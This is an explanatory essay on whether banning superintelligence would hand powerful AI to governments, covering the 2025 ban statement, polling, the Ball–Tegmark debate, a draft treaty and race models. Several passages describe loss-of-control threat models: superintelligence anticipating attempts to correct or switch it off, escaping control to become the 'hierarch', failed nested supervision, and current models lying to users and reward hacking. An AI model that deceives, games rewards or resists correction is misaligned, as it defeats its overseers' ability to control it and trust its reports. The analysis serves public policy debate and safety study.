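# Would a ban on superintelligence move powerful AI from companies to governments?

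## What a ban would forbid, and who builds advanced AI now

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies have announced that they intend to. Since October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many prominent scientists and politicians, have signed a call to prohibit its development. Some critics of such a ban accept that it might stop companies, but argue that governments would keep building the technology and end up as the only ones that have it. Supporters answer that a proper ban would apply to governments too.

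### What the words mean

The definition sets a high bar. A program that beats every human at chess does not meet it, and neither does one that writes software faster than any programmer but plans badly.

American officials now use the same word for something much wider. President Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition, taken from an existing statute, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by humans, so it includes spam filters. The order does not change the scope of existing law, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), but the president's science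 adviser must now draft a new statutory definition to propose to Congress.

Usage since then has been inconsistent. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms side by side on departments' websites. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for systems at or near real superintelligence. In the same week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, in the ordinary sense of the word. Readers of official American texts from after September 2026 therefore have to check whether the term means a machine beyond all human ability or software that makes predictions.

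A ban on superintelligence makes its development illegal for everyone the law binds, and no developer can apply for permission. A pause halts work for a time, usually on a wider class of systems. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2025 call for a ban, asked developers to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, contrasts that letter with the 2025 call, which he reads as leaving ordinary AI development alone. Licensing lets work continue, but a developer must first satisfy an authority, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines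 all three. It would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require that department's approval before public release.

Bans also differ in how long they last and whom they bind. A conditional ban can be lifted once stated conditions are met. A universal ban covers companies as well as governments, including their militaries and contractors. A companies-only ban leaves governments free to build superintelligence, because the law either exempts them or does not mention them.

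### The statement of October 2025

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. A government therefore could not end such a ban with only its scientists' approval or only a popular vote. The preamble singles out companies as having the stated goal of building superintelligence, but the prohibition applies to development itself, with no exemption for states.

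The institute does not specify who would measure the scientific consensus, how much public support counts as strong, or which body would announce that the conditions had been met. Max Tegmark, its president, defended the statement's brevity by arguing that people could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, agrees with Ball on this but thinks it is acceptable to declare a goal before having a policy for reaching it.

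Even the word "ban" is open to dispute. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, who called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell has a point, since a prohibition that ends on good evidence of safety works rather like licensing with one very demanding test. But nobody may build superintelligence until that test is passed, so "conditional ban" is accurate enough.

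The press release also contains a looser definition than the statement. Superintelligence in the statement outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in Hardin's text the threshold is "most" of them. The difference could matter a good deal in law, because a system that surpassed everyone at software, mathematics and science but lagged elsewhere might meet Hardin's definition and not the statement's.

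The signatories have unusually diverse politics and backgrounds. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research; Steve Bannon, a strategist and Trump ally; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was once the highest-ranking officer in the US military; Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition on the site of the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that published its own one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

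Most of these people fear loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Nobody has yet shown how to make a system far more capable than its makers reliably do what they want, and such a system could anticipate their attempts to correct it or switch it off. An army laboratory or a rival country would face the same unsolved technical problem as a company. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, wrote that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something that it demonstrably cannot control. Some of the builders share the worry. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, as Giella reports. For people with this fear, a ban that only moved the work from companies to a government would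 not achieve its purpose.

### What the poll measured

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Its campaign relies on two figures from the poll, both of which need some explanation: 64% of Americans agree that superintelligence should wait, and only 5% support the status quo.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's online survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The sample was weighted to match the national population, and the stated margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples such as planning a military campaign or designing better AI. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. When asked how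 such AI should be developed, 30% chose "never". A further 34%, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, wanted development only after confirmation that people can control the technology and make it safe. These two groups make up the 64%, and those who chose "never", nearly half of that total, go further than the statement, which allows for the ban to end.

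The 5% figure is less reliable. Hardin presents it as support for "the current status quo of unregulated development", but according to the institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), these respondents chose the answer that developers should build the technology "as quickly as possible". Another option, development through normal business processes, arguably describes the present arrangement better. Bryson Gillette puts those who chose either of these answers at 16% for superhuman AI. When Tegmark says that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, he counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of racing, including those with no firm view. Even with the 16% figure, people who want no development for now outnumber those content to proceed by four to one.

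Respondents liked other restrictions just as well. Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety (a separate question from the one that produced the first 64%). Because people could favour several of these at once, the poll is better evidence that they want caution than that they prefer a ban to licensing. When the pollsters asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators close behind, and technology companies fourth. That question was about who should decide, not who should build it, so it isn't evidence that the public wants the state to build advanced AI. Some 65% considered the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology a good reason not to develop it, almost the same share as the 66% who cited AI becoming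 impossible to control.

### Who builds frontier AI

Companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. The leading developers are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their nearest rivals are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Companies also own most of the computing power needed to build these models.

Governments take part mainly as customers and gatekeepers. The US Department of Energy, for instance, funds scientific projects that use AI. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to work with private firms on protecting government and private systems. It also encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days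 before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On paper, the order falls short of licensing because developers need no approval. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

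The same administration is hostile to an international ban. Roll Call reports that Trump, at the United Nations that month, repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Given his new vocabulary, he may have meant AI in general. Either way, he described a race between countries, though for now companies are developing the technology.

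Their models are improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks them by "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take. On METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

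AI also speeds up the development of better AI. METR was allowed to examine one company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as described in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own research work probably explains most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

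The models' judgment lags behind their other abilities. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the strict definition, these public models are not superintelligent.

How much a ban would forbid depends on how close superintelligence is. In his commentary on the 2025 statement, Mowshowitz argued that its loudest opponents, who thought superintelligence was far off, had little to fear from a ban because it would hardly affect ordinary AI development for some years. In November 2026 he wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit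 a bottleneck. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a ban on superintelligence would soon forbid work that the leading companies are already doing.

A ban that bound those companies would stop nearly everyone who builds frontier AI today. It would not by itself remove the reasons a government might have for wanting the technology, one of which Trump has stated plainly.

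## Three worries: that it is built, who holds it, and how a ban is enforced

People who object that a ban would strengthen governments may fear either that the state would end up holding superintelligence or that officials enforcing the ban would gain too much power over everyone else. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They respond to both worries on the book's website, where they answer readers' questions.

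### An answer and its footnote

In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology and have used it, for instance against chemical weapons. They argue that closing one line of research would matter a great deal to the AI industry but add very little to what states already regulate. They also argue that the ban would not have to be invasive, because a leading AI system currently requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a huge supply of electricity, which the average person does not have.

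This part of the answer concerns government overreach, meaning excessive or abused state power over people and firms, here in enforcing the ban. It leaves open whether an army would be allowed to build superintelligence. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they want treaties that forbid governments to build it too, and that they are not asking for state actors to take over the work from corporations.

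Neither reply answers the worry that the other addresses. A government could enforce a ban as gently as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, inspecting large data centres and leaving everyone else alone, but exempt its defence ministry. The state would then be the only builder of superintelligence. Even if a treaty bound every government and they all kept it, the police might still search researchers' homes, read their messages and imprison them for publishing an algorithm.

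The precedents on the page differ in the same way. Nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, which is reasonable evidence against the worry about overreach. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons, so it will not reassure anyone who fears a state monopoly. The ban on chemical weapons is a better precedent for both replies, since it bars governments themselves from having the weapons.

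The footnote describes the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want but gives no reason to think governments would keep it. They also rule out building superintelligence only "in anything like today's world", which leaves open who might build it later. Dean Ball starts from that open question when he argues that proving safety requires an authorised builder.

### What goes wrong, and for whom

The worry about superintelligence being built at all is mostly about loss of control, which would harm everyone, including the system's makers and their rivals. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes a wider view in *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that the fundamental problem is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. On that view, even a perfectly obedient system could lead to catastrophe if it helped enough people make weapons.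 The remedy for this worry is for nobody to build the system.

The worry about who holds superintelligence applies even if it works exactly as its operators want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power between people without acting independently, because surveillance, prediction and persuasion all strengthen whoever controls the system. The harm falls on those outside the controlling group, such as citizens, competitors and other countries. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which a government's control can grow at the people's expense.

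If the worry is that a government will hold superintelligence, the remedy is to bind the state. But a rule that bound only the state would leave companies free to hold the same power, which is why Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants to make sure that no single person, corporation or government can abuse it. Concentrated power is also not a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly holds that anyone predicting disaster should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Critics who fear a transfer to the state should therefore explain why courts, elections and rival agencies would not restrain a government that had superintelligence.

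A government can overreach without having powerful AI itself. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), which discusses AI regulation generally, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could use them to suppress a model that criticised its tariffs or refused to help with mass surveillance. Such overreach would harm developers, researchers, owners of computer chips and, through them, the public.

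*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests preventing overreach by giving enforcers narrow powers, requiring transparency and sharing control among several countries. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, and includes a full draft treaty. The treaty's main limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for training a model. A numerical limit leaves officials less room for the abuses that Dwarkesh Patel describes than a test of whether a model is "safe" would. The protection is incomplete, because the head of the treaty's technical body could change that number, or the boundaries of forbidden research, for thirty days without anyone's approval if waiting would create a security risk.

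### Four cases

The three worries can occur in different combinations. The table covers only superintelligence. Its middle column is based on the assumption that whoever holds the superintelligence can control it.

| Case | Does someone build it? | Could the wrong party hold it? | Does enforcement go too far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race and there is no ban | Yes | Yes, a company's leaders | No |
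| A government has a monopoly but leaves citizens' daily lives alone | Yes | Yes, the government | No |
| A universal ban, lightly enforced | Only if someone evades the ban | Only if someone evades the ban | No |
| A universal ban, harshly enforced | Only if someone evades the ban | Only if someone evades the ban | Yes |

Scher and colleagues expect the race between private companies to leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the technology, with minimal public oversight. They use this to answer the charge that their treaty would enable authoritarianism. They concede that the treaty's monitoring could be abused, but consider the present course far riskier. A reader who fears government overreach more than a private concentration of power could accept the same facts and still reach a different conclusion.

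Critics of a ban have the state monopoly in mind. It could look harmless for years, since the government in the example does not interfere with anyone. But if that government began to interfere, citizens might have no means of resisting it. Milder policing of the ban would not help them, because the danger comes from the monopoly itself.

The two universal bans differ only in how governments enforce them, and governments may not have that choice for long. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Why a research ban?* that the necessary measures would become onerous if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, unmonitored. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But better algorithms have been cutting the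 computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four more years at that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take 81 times fewer, and the cluster could reach it in about nine days.

Governments would then have to monitor much smaller machines or stop the research that makes algorithms more efficient. Both the book's website and the draft treaty favour stopping the research, which would also be intrusive, but for far fewer people. The longer governments wait to impose a ban, the harsher its enforcement would probably have to be.

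A ban on superintelligence would also leave governments with the AI that already exists. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that an existing model could examine one frame from each camera every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Neither ban in the table would prevent this surveillance, because it does not require anything close to superintelligence.

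### Why the holder matters only if someone can control the system

Asking who should hold superintelligence assumes that somebody can. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Without a method of control, an American company, the Pentagon and a Chinese ministry would all get the same result. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar claim in the subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion*, which says that the agents companies are racing to create "would absorb power, not grant it".

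Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider both possibilities in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. International relations are anarchic in that no authority stands above states. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy it led. If the system escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch".

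Much of the argument about a transfer to the state depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled. Someone who thinks control is impossible has little reason to fear a state monopoly in particular, while a critic who thinks it is achievable has good reason to care whether a company or a government builds it first. That critic will not be satisfied by the reply that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless.

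The evidence does not settle who is right. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, but argues that the uncertainty is large enough to justify sustained study. It also recommends analysing misuse by people separately from risks that arise in the system itself. This is close to the distinction between worrying about who holds superintelligence and worrying that it is built at all.

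Loss of control can also be partial. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes three levels: harm that people can contain easily, severe damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and permanent loss of control at maximum severity. Who builds the system could matter a good deal at the lower two levels, because one organisation may notice trouble sooner than another or be more willing to shut the system down. A government could also dominate its citizens with a system that it controlled only most of the time. The conclusion that a change of builder changes little is therefore fair only at the highest level.

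Better methods of control would make superintelligence safer to build, but also more useful to anyone who wanted to rule with it. Bengio argues that even if researchers learned how to control superintelligence, the world would still lack the political institutions to prevent its abuse. Dwarkesh Patel says that if researchers succeeded in making AI follow its operators' intentions, the result would look like an army of extremely obedient employees who never question a government's orders.

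*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* observes that alerting officials to the power of AI they could control is a separate project from alerting them to the danger of AI they could not. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across most tasks.) The distinction matters for how people campaign for a ban, because a minister who has heard only about the power has a reason to acquire the technology.

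### A ban that no state would keep

The distinction would matter little if a universal ban could not bind states. Critics cited in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* warn that a prohibition would drive research underground or to less trustworthy state actors. If they are right, a universal ban would in practice bind only companies.

Supporters reply that a state has no interest in keeping the option open. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that could strip every state of its sovereignty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect even hostile governments to comply once their leaders believe that superintelligence would kill them too, though they accept that it is an open question whether leaders will believe this. They would have the treaty's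 members use military force against a country that pressed ahead.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the reply mathematically. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the model, two rival states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins safely gains a benefit of 1, while a catastrophe gives both states a loss of C, which can be much larger than 1. The best choice depends on C, how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth compared with losing, and how certain both sides are that superintelligence is possible.

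The model has four kinds of outcome:

- Both states pause, because they consider a catastrophe so costly that racing is not worth it.
- Both race, because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. This happens most readily when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will cheat, so the result depends on trust.
- The leader pauses and the state that is behind races to overtake it.

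A much simpler calculation than the full model shows why C matters so much. Suppose that a state is sure to win if it races and would otherwise lose safely and receive nothing. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of racing is 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C is greater than about 5.7. If the risk is only 5%, C has to exceed 19 before the expected value becomes negative. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a state that put the risk at 5% might be reckless enough to try, but they deny that the risk is anywhere near that low.

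The model shows that a ban can serve a state's own interests, so a state need not always want to cheat. But Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. They think it is growing because governments and the public see more danger than they used to. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A gap that small leaves the two sides nearly level, which is when the temptation to race is strongest. In the model, growing certainty that superintelligence is possible also encourages racing, so rapid technical progress could increase both the fear of catastrophe and the hope of victory.

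Even if every state cheated, governments alone would have superintelligence only if they kept enforcing the ban against companies while breaking it themselves. A government intent on winning would have an obvious reason to let its companies resume work, since they have most of the chips and experienced staff. An openly broken ban would more likely lead to a renewed race. The transfer that critics fear would require a government to keep its own companies shut down while building in secret.

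The remedy for secret building is better inspection of governments. Inspectors who could find a hidden military project would need broad access to data centres and researchers, so guarding against a transfer of powerful AI to the state can increase the risk of overreach.

### An agency that gathers the chips

A government could also comply for years and then use what it had learned from enforcing the ban. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, bring it into a declared facility, and register its location and contents. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move, with their owners using them remotely. The commentary on the draft suggests that the United States could do this through eminent domain, the power to take private property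 for public use with compensation.

One purpose of gathering the chips is to make them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, but this would also make them easier for the host government to seize. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips intact could allow a country to break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly, whereas a country whose chips and factories had been dismantled might need a decade or more to replace them. Their proposal keeps the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

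How much the register would help a government seize a site depends on the site's size. Intelligence agencies can probably already find data centres with around 10,000 advanced chips, so a government would not need a treaty to locate the largest ones. Governments can also put pressure on companies in other ways. Dwarkesh Patel recounts that when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, officials threatened the company under two laws written for other purposes. He still thinks an agency designed for AI would be a huge temptation to any government that wanted control. The objection is strongest for smaller clusters and for the legal authority to move them.

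American officials faced a similar problem with atomic energy in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority should own the plants and stockpiles and distribute them among countries in a strategic balance. If one nation seized the installations on its territory, this would be "a clear signal of warlike intent", and the others could still respond. The approach was never tried. The congressional study *The Baruch Plan* records that the attempt at international control failed and the nuclear arms race followed.

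The draft AI treaty has some comparable protections, including foreign inspectors on site and possibly switches that would let its executive council, initially the United States and China, disable chips remotely. But it gathers the chips within each country and doesn't try to balance them between countries, so the state with the most computing power would have the most to gain from a seizure.

A seizure of this kind would raise two worries, because the government would have abused an enforcement power against the owners and thereby gained the means to build superintelligence alone. The two problems would need separate remedies. A court could compensate the owners in full and still leave the government with the chips. If foreign inspectors managed to switch the chips off, the government could not build with them, but the owners would still have lost their property.

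## Whether proving safety requires an authorised builder

A conditional ban ends once people are confident that superintelligence would be safe. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that nobody can gain that confidence without first building much of the system. If he is right, lifting the ban would require an authorised builder, a body permitted to do research that the law forbids to everyone else.

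### Ball's argument

Ball made his case in posts in October 2025, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its statement, and more fully that November in a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president. In the transcript, published in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the argument has four steps:

1. A legislature has to define superintelligence in a statute, and any definition is likely to cover systems that people would want. In practice the law would forbid the model two generations ahead. With GPT-5 on the market, GPT-6 would be legal and GPT-7 would not.
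2. Researchers cannot discover whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. They have to build it, or at least big parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting.
3. The ban makes that work illegal, so only a specially sanctioned group may do it.
4. That group has a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", which could itself be dangerous.

Ball was cautious about the last step, and he doubted that governments would cooperate well enough to impose a ban at all. He fears a monopoly, and when the host, Liron Shapira, asked for his worst case, he described a society rather like that of the Middle Ages, in which a few people control the technology, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their own lives. He thinks that many kinds of regulation, including licensing, make this outcome substantially more likely.

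Ball worries much less about loss of control. He put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made up the number on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if governments kept regulating AI as little as they did then. Someone who shares Tegmark's estimate might accept a monopoly to avoid catastrophe, but someone who shares Ball's has little reason to. The second step, however, is a claim about how research works, and it could be true on either estimate.

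### A ban with no way out

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he "would have remained silent" if the statement had simply said that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to the requirement to wait for proof of safety because he did not see how existing research could proceed under it.

Nobody has to demonstrate safety under a permanent ban, so there is no work for an authorised builder. Ball's argument therefore applies when a government wants to lift a ban or prepare to lift it. It gives no reason to think that a ban requires a monopoly while it is in force. The statement's two conditions limit when governments may end the prohibition, but nobody has to try to meet them. Governments could leave the ban in place for decades without giving anyone a monopoly, though they would forgo whatever good superintelligence might have done, and that loss could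 be large.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised by the remark. He had assumed that the statement's drafters included the clause to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. The debate gives some reason to agree with him, since superintelligence is just as hard to define for a permanent ban, and a clumsy definition would forbid GPT-7 for good. Ball has at least two objections, and only one concerns who would do the safety research.

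The blogger Scott Alexander, like Tegmark, defended stating a principle before working out a mechanism. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argued that this lets people see how many others share their view. Ball accepted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. Alexander's defence explains why someone might sign the statement, but not how the ban would end.

Alexander also asked why the ban Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. This question is harder for Ball to answer because, without a ban, the first company to build a controllable superintelligence would hold much the same power as the cartel Ball imagined, without anyone having authorised it.

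Mowshowitz complains that Ball offers only two choices: build superintelligence as soon as it is possible, or stop it by creating a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He believes there are others, and he is right that people can oppose the first without endorsing the second. However, he does not describe a third option in any detail, whereas Tegmark does.

### Making companies prove it

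Tegmark told Ball that a law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing the harms that society refuses to accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. A company would then have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that its system would not cause these harms. As with medicines, the requirements would be light for harmless products and heavy for dangerous ones. Tegmark expected that nobody could yet show that superintelligence would be safe in this sense, and he was content to wait 20 years until somebody could.

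This would avoid the monopoly in Ball's third step, because any company could apply. As Ball pointed out, it would also be a licensing regime rather than a ban. Whether it answers his second step depends on when a company has to supply its proof, which varies among the industries Tegmark compares with AI. A drug company makes a drug, tries it on a few people and then seeks approval to sell it. If AI companies worked this way, they would build superintelligence first and then ask permission to release it. That would concede Ball's point that the evidence comes from building, and it would allow the development that the statement would prohibit.

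Before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, by contrast, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. This is closer to what Tegmark needs, since he also said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence "before it can be controlled". But engineers can do that calculation because they understand how a reactor works. Scher and colleagues limit computing power in their draft treaty because nobody can confidently predict, before training a new AI, what it will be able to do.

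*The Direct Institutional Plan*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes national laws that combine a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence with licensing. Here too, before running an AI, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities. If "running" includes tests, a company would have to rely on the system's design or an analysis of its inner workings.

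Ball also had practical objections to licensing. He said aviation regulators ask manufacturers for checkable statements about parts of a plane, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such statements for a technology as general as AI. He also expected the list of forbidden harms to grow until it included job losses, which would let established industries use the law to block competition. He would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but such a law would not particularly concern him. He was much more worried about a panel of unions and other interested groups judging whether a model would be good for the economy.

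But Ball said he would support a requirement based on concrete tests of models if someone could formulate them. So he and Tegmark disagree more about whether anyone yet knows what evidence to ask for than about whether companies should have to produce it.

A critic whom Mowshowitz names only as Simeon also replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising them, and that developers can prove safety before they build. He thought Ball had assumed a needlessly bad arrangement, because alternatives would provide more safety for the same amount of centralisation. Biology offers some support for his first claim. Researchers who work on dangerous pathogens need special facilities and prior approval, as Tegmark described, but more than one laboratory can qualify.

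Nuclear weapons are a less comfortable precedent because they show how a state can forbid a technology to everyone else while remaining its authorised builder, which is the outcome Ball fears. Tegmark used them to argue that some technologies are too dangerous for society to learn by trial and error. He pointed out that neither he nor Ball may buy a hydrogen bomb, and that he may not start plutonium research in his laboratory at MIT. But the US government has hydrogen bombs and pays people to study plutonium.

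Mowshowitz agrees with part of Simeon's reply but does not think that anyone can ever "prove" a superintelligence safe. He writes that with most technologies, people reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The statement requires broad scientific consensus, which is a lower standard than proof. Scientists could reach consensus from several kinds of incomplete evidence, so the question is how much they could collect while the ban was in force.

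### What researchers could learn without building it

A ban need not stop safety research on weaker systems. A company could still train a model below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations if it used approved techniques and American and Chinese inspectors consented. Below 10²² operations, it would need no permission. Older models would also remain available. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many had published the trained parameters so that anyone could run them.

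The treaty's technical body could also authorise exceptions, including for safety evaluations, and these could involve training above the main limit under its supervision. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. A ban can therefore permit some of the research that would help to end it, and a company or university could do that research, so Ball's third step does not necessarily follow. However, if the technical body kept granting exceptions to one laboratory, that laboratory could become a small version of his sanctioned group.

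Research on algorithms would be more restricted. The treaty would prohibit some sensitive research and control the rest, which could continue if researchers made it available for review. Work on understanding existing models would often be unrestricted, because the treaty covers only research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. The hard cases would be training methods that make a model both better behaved and more capable. Officials would have to decide which methods to allow, and Ball's worry about existing research is most reasonable here.

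Existing models already provide evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed to stop them from lying to users or "reward hacking", which means exploiting unintended ways to get a high score. These problems should be far easier than controlling a superintelligence, so the failures suggest that researchers are not ready to control one. Ball himself changed his mind because of a system weaker than superintelligence. He had opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, he concluded that the risk of biological and cyber attacks had risen. He supported a narrower bill the following year.

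Theory can also help rule out a bad plan. Tegmark and three MIT students studied a proposal in which people would supervise an AI somewhat more capable than themselves, which would supervise a still more capable one, and so on. He reported that control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Producing that estimate didn't require building a superintelligence, though its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

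All of this evidence gives stronger grounds for refusing permission than for granting it. A method that fails on a weak model probably won't work on a stronger one, but success on a weak model doesn't guarantee that the method will keep working. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, when people might be unable to recover from a mistake. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a partial answer, which is to look for methods that keep working reliably as models grow. A steady trend across many sizes of model would be better evidence than a single success, but researchers would still have to extrapolate beyond the largest system they had tested.

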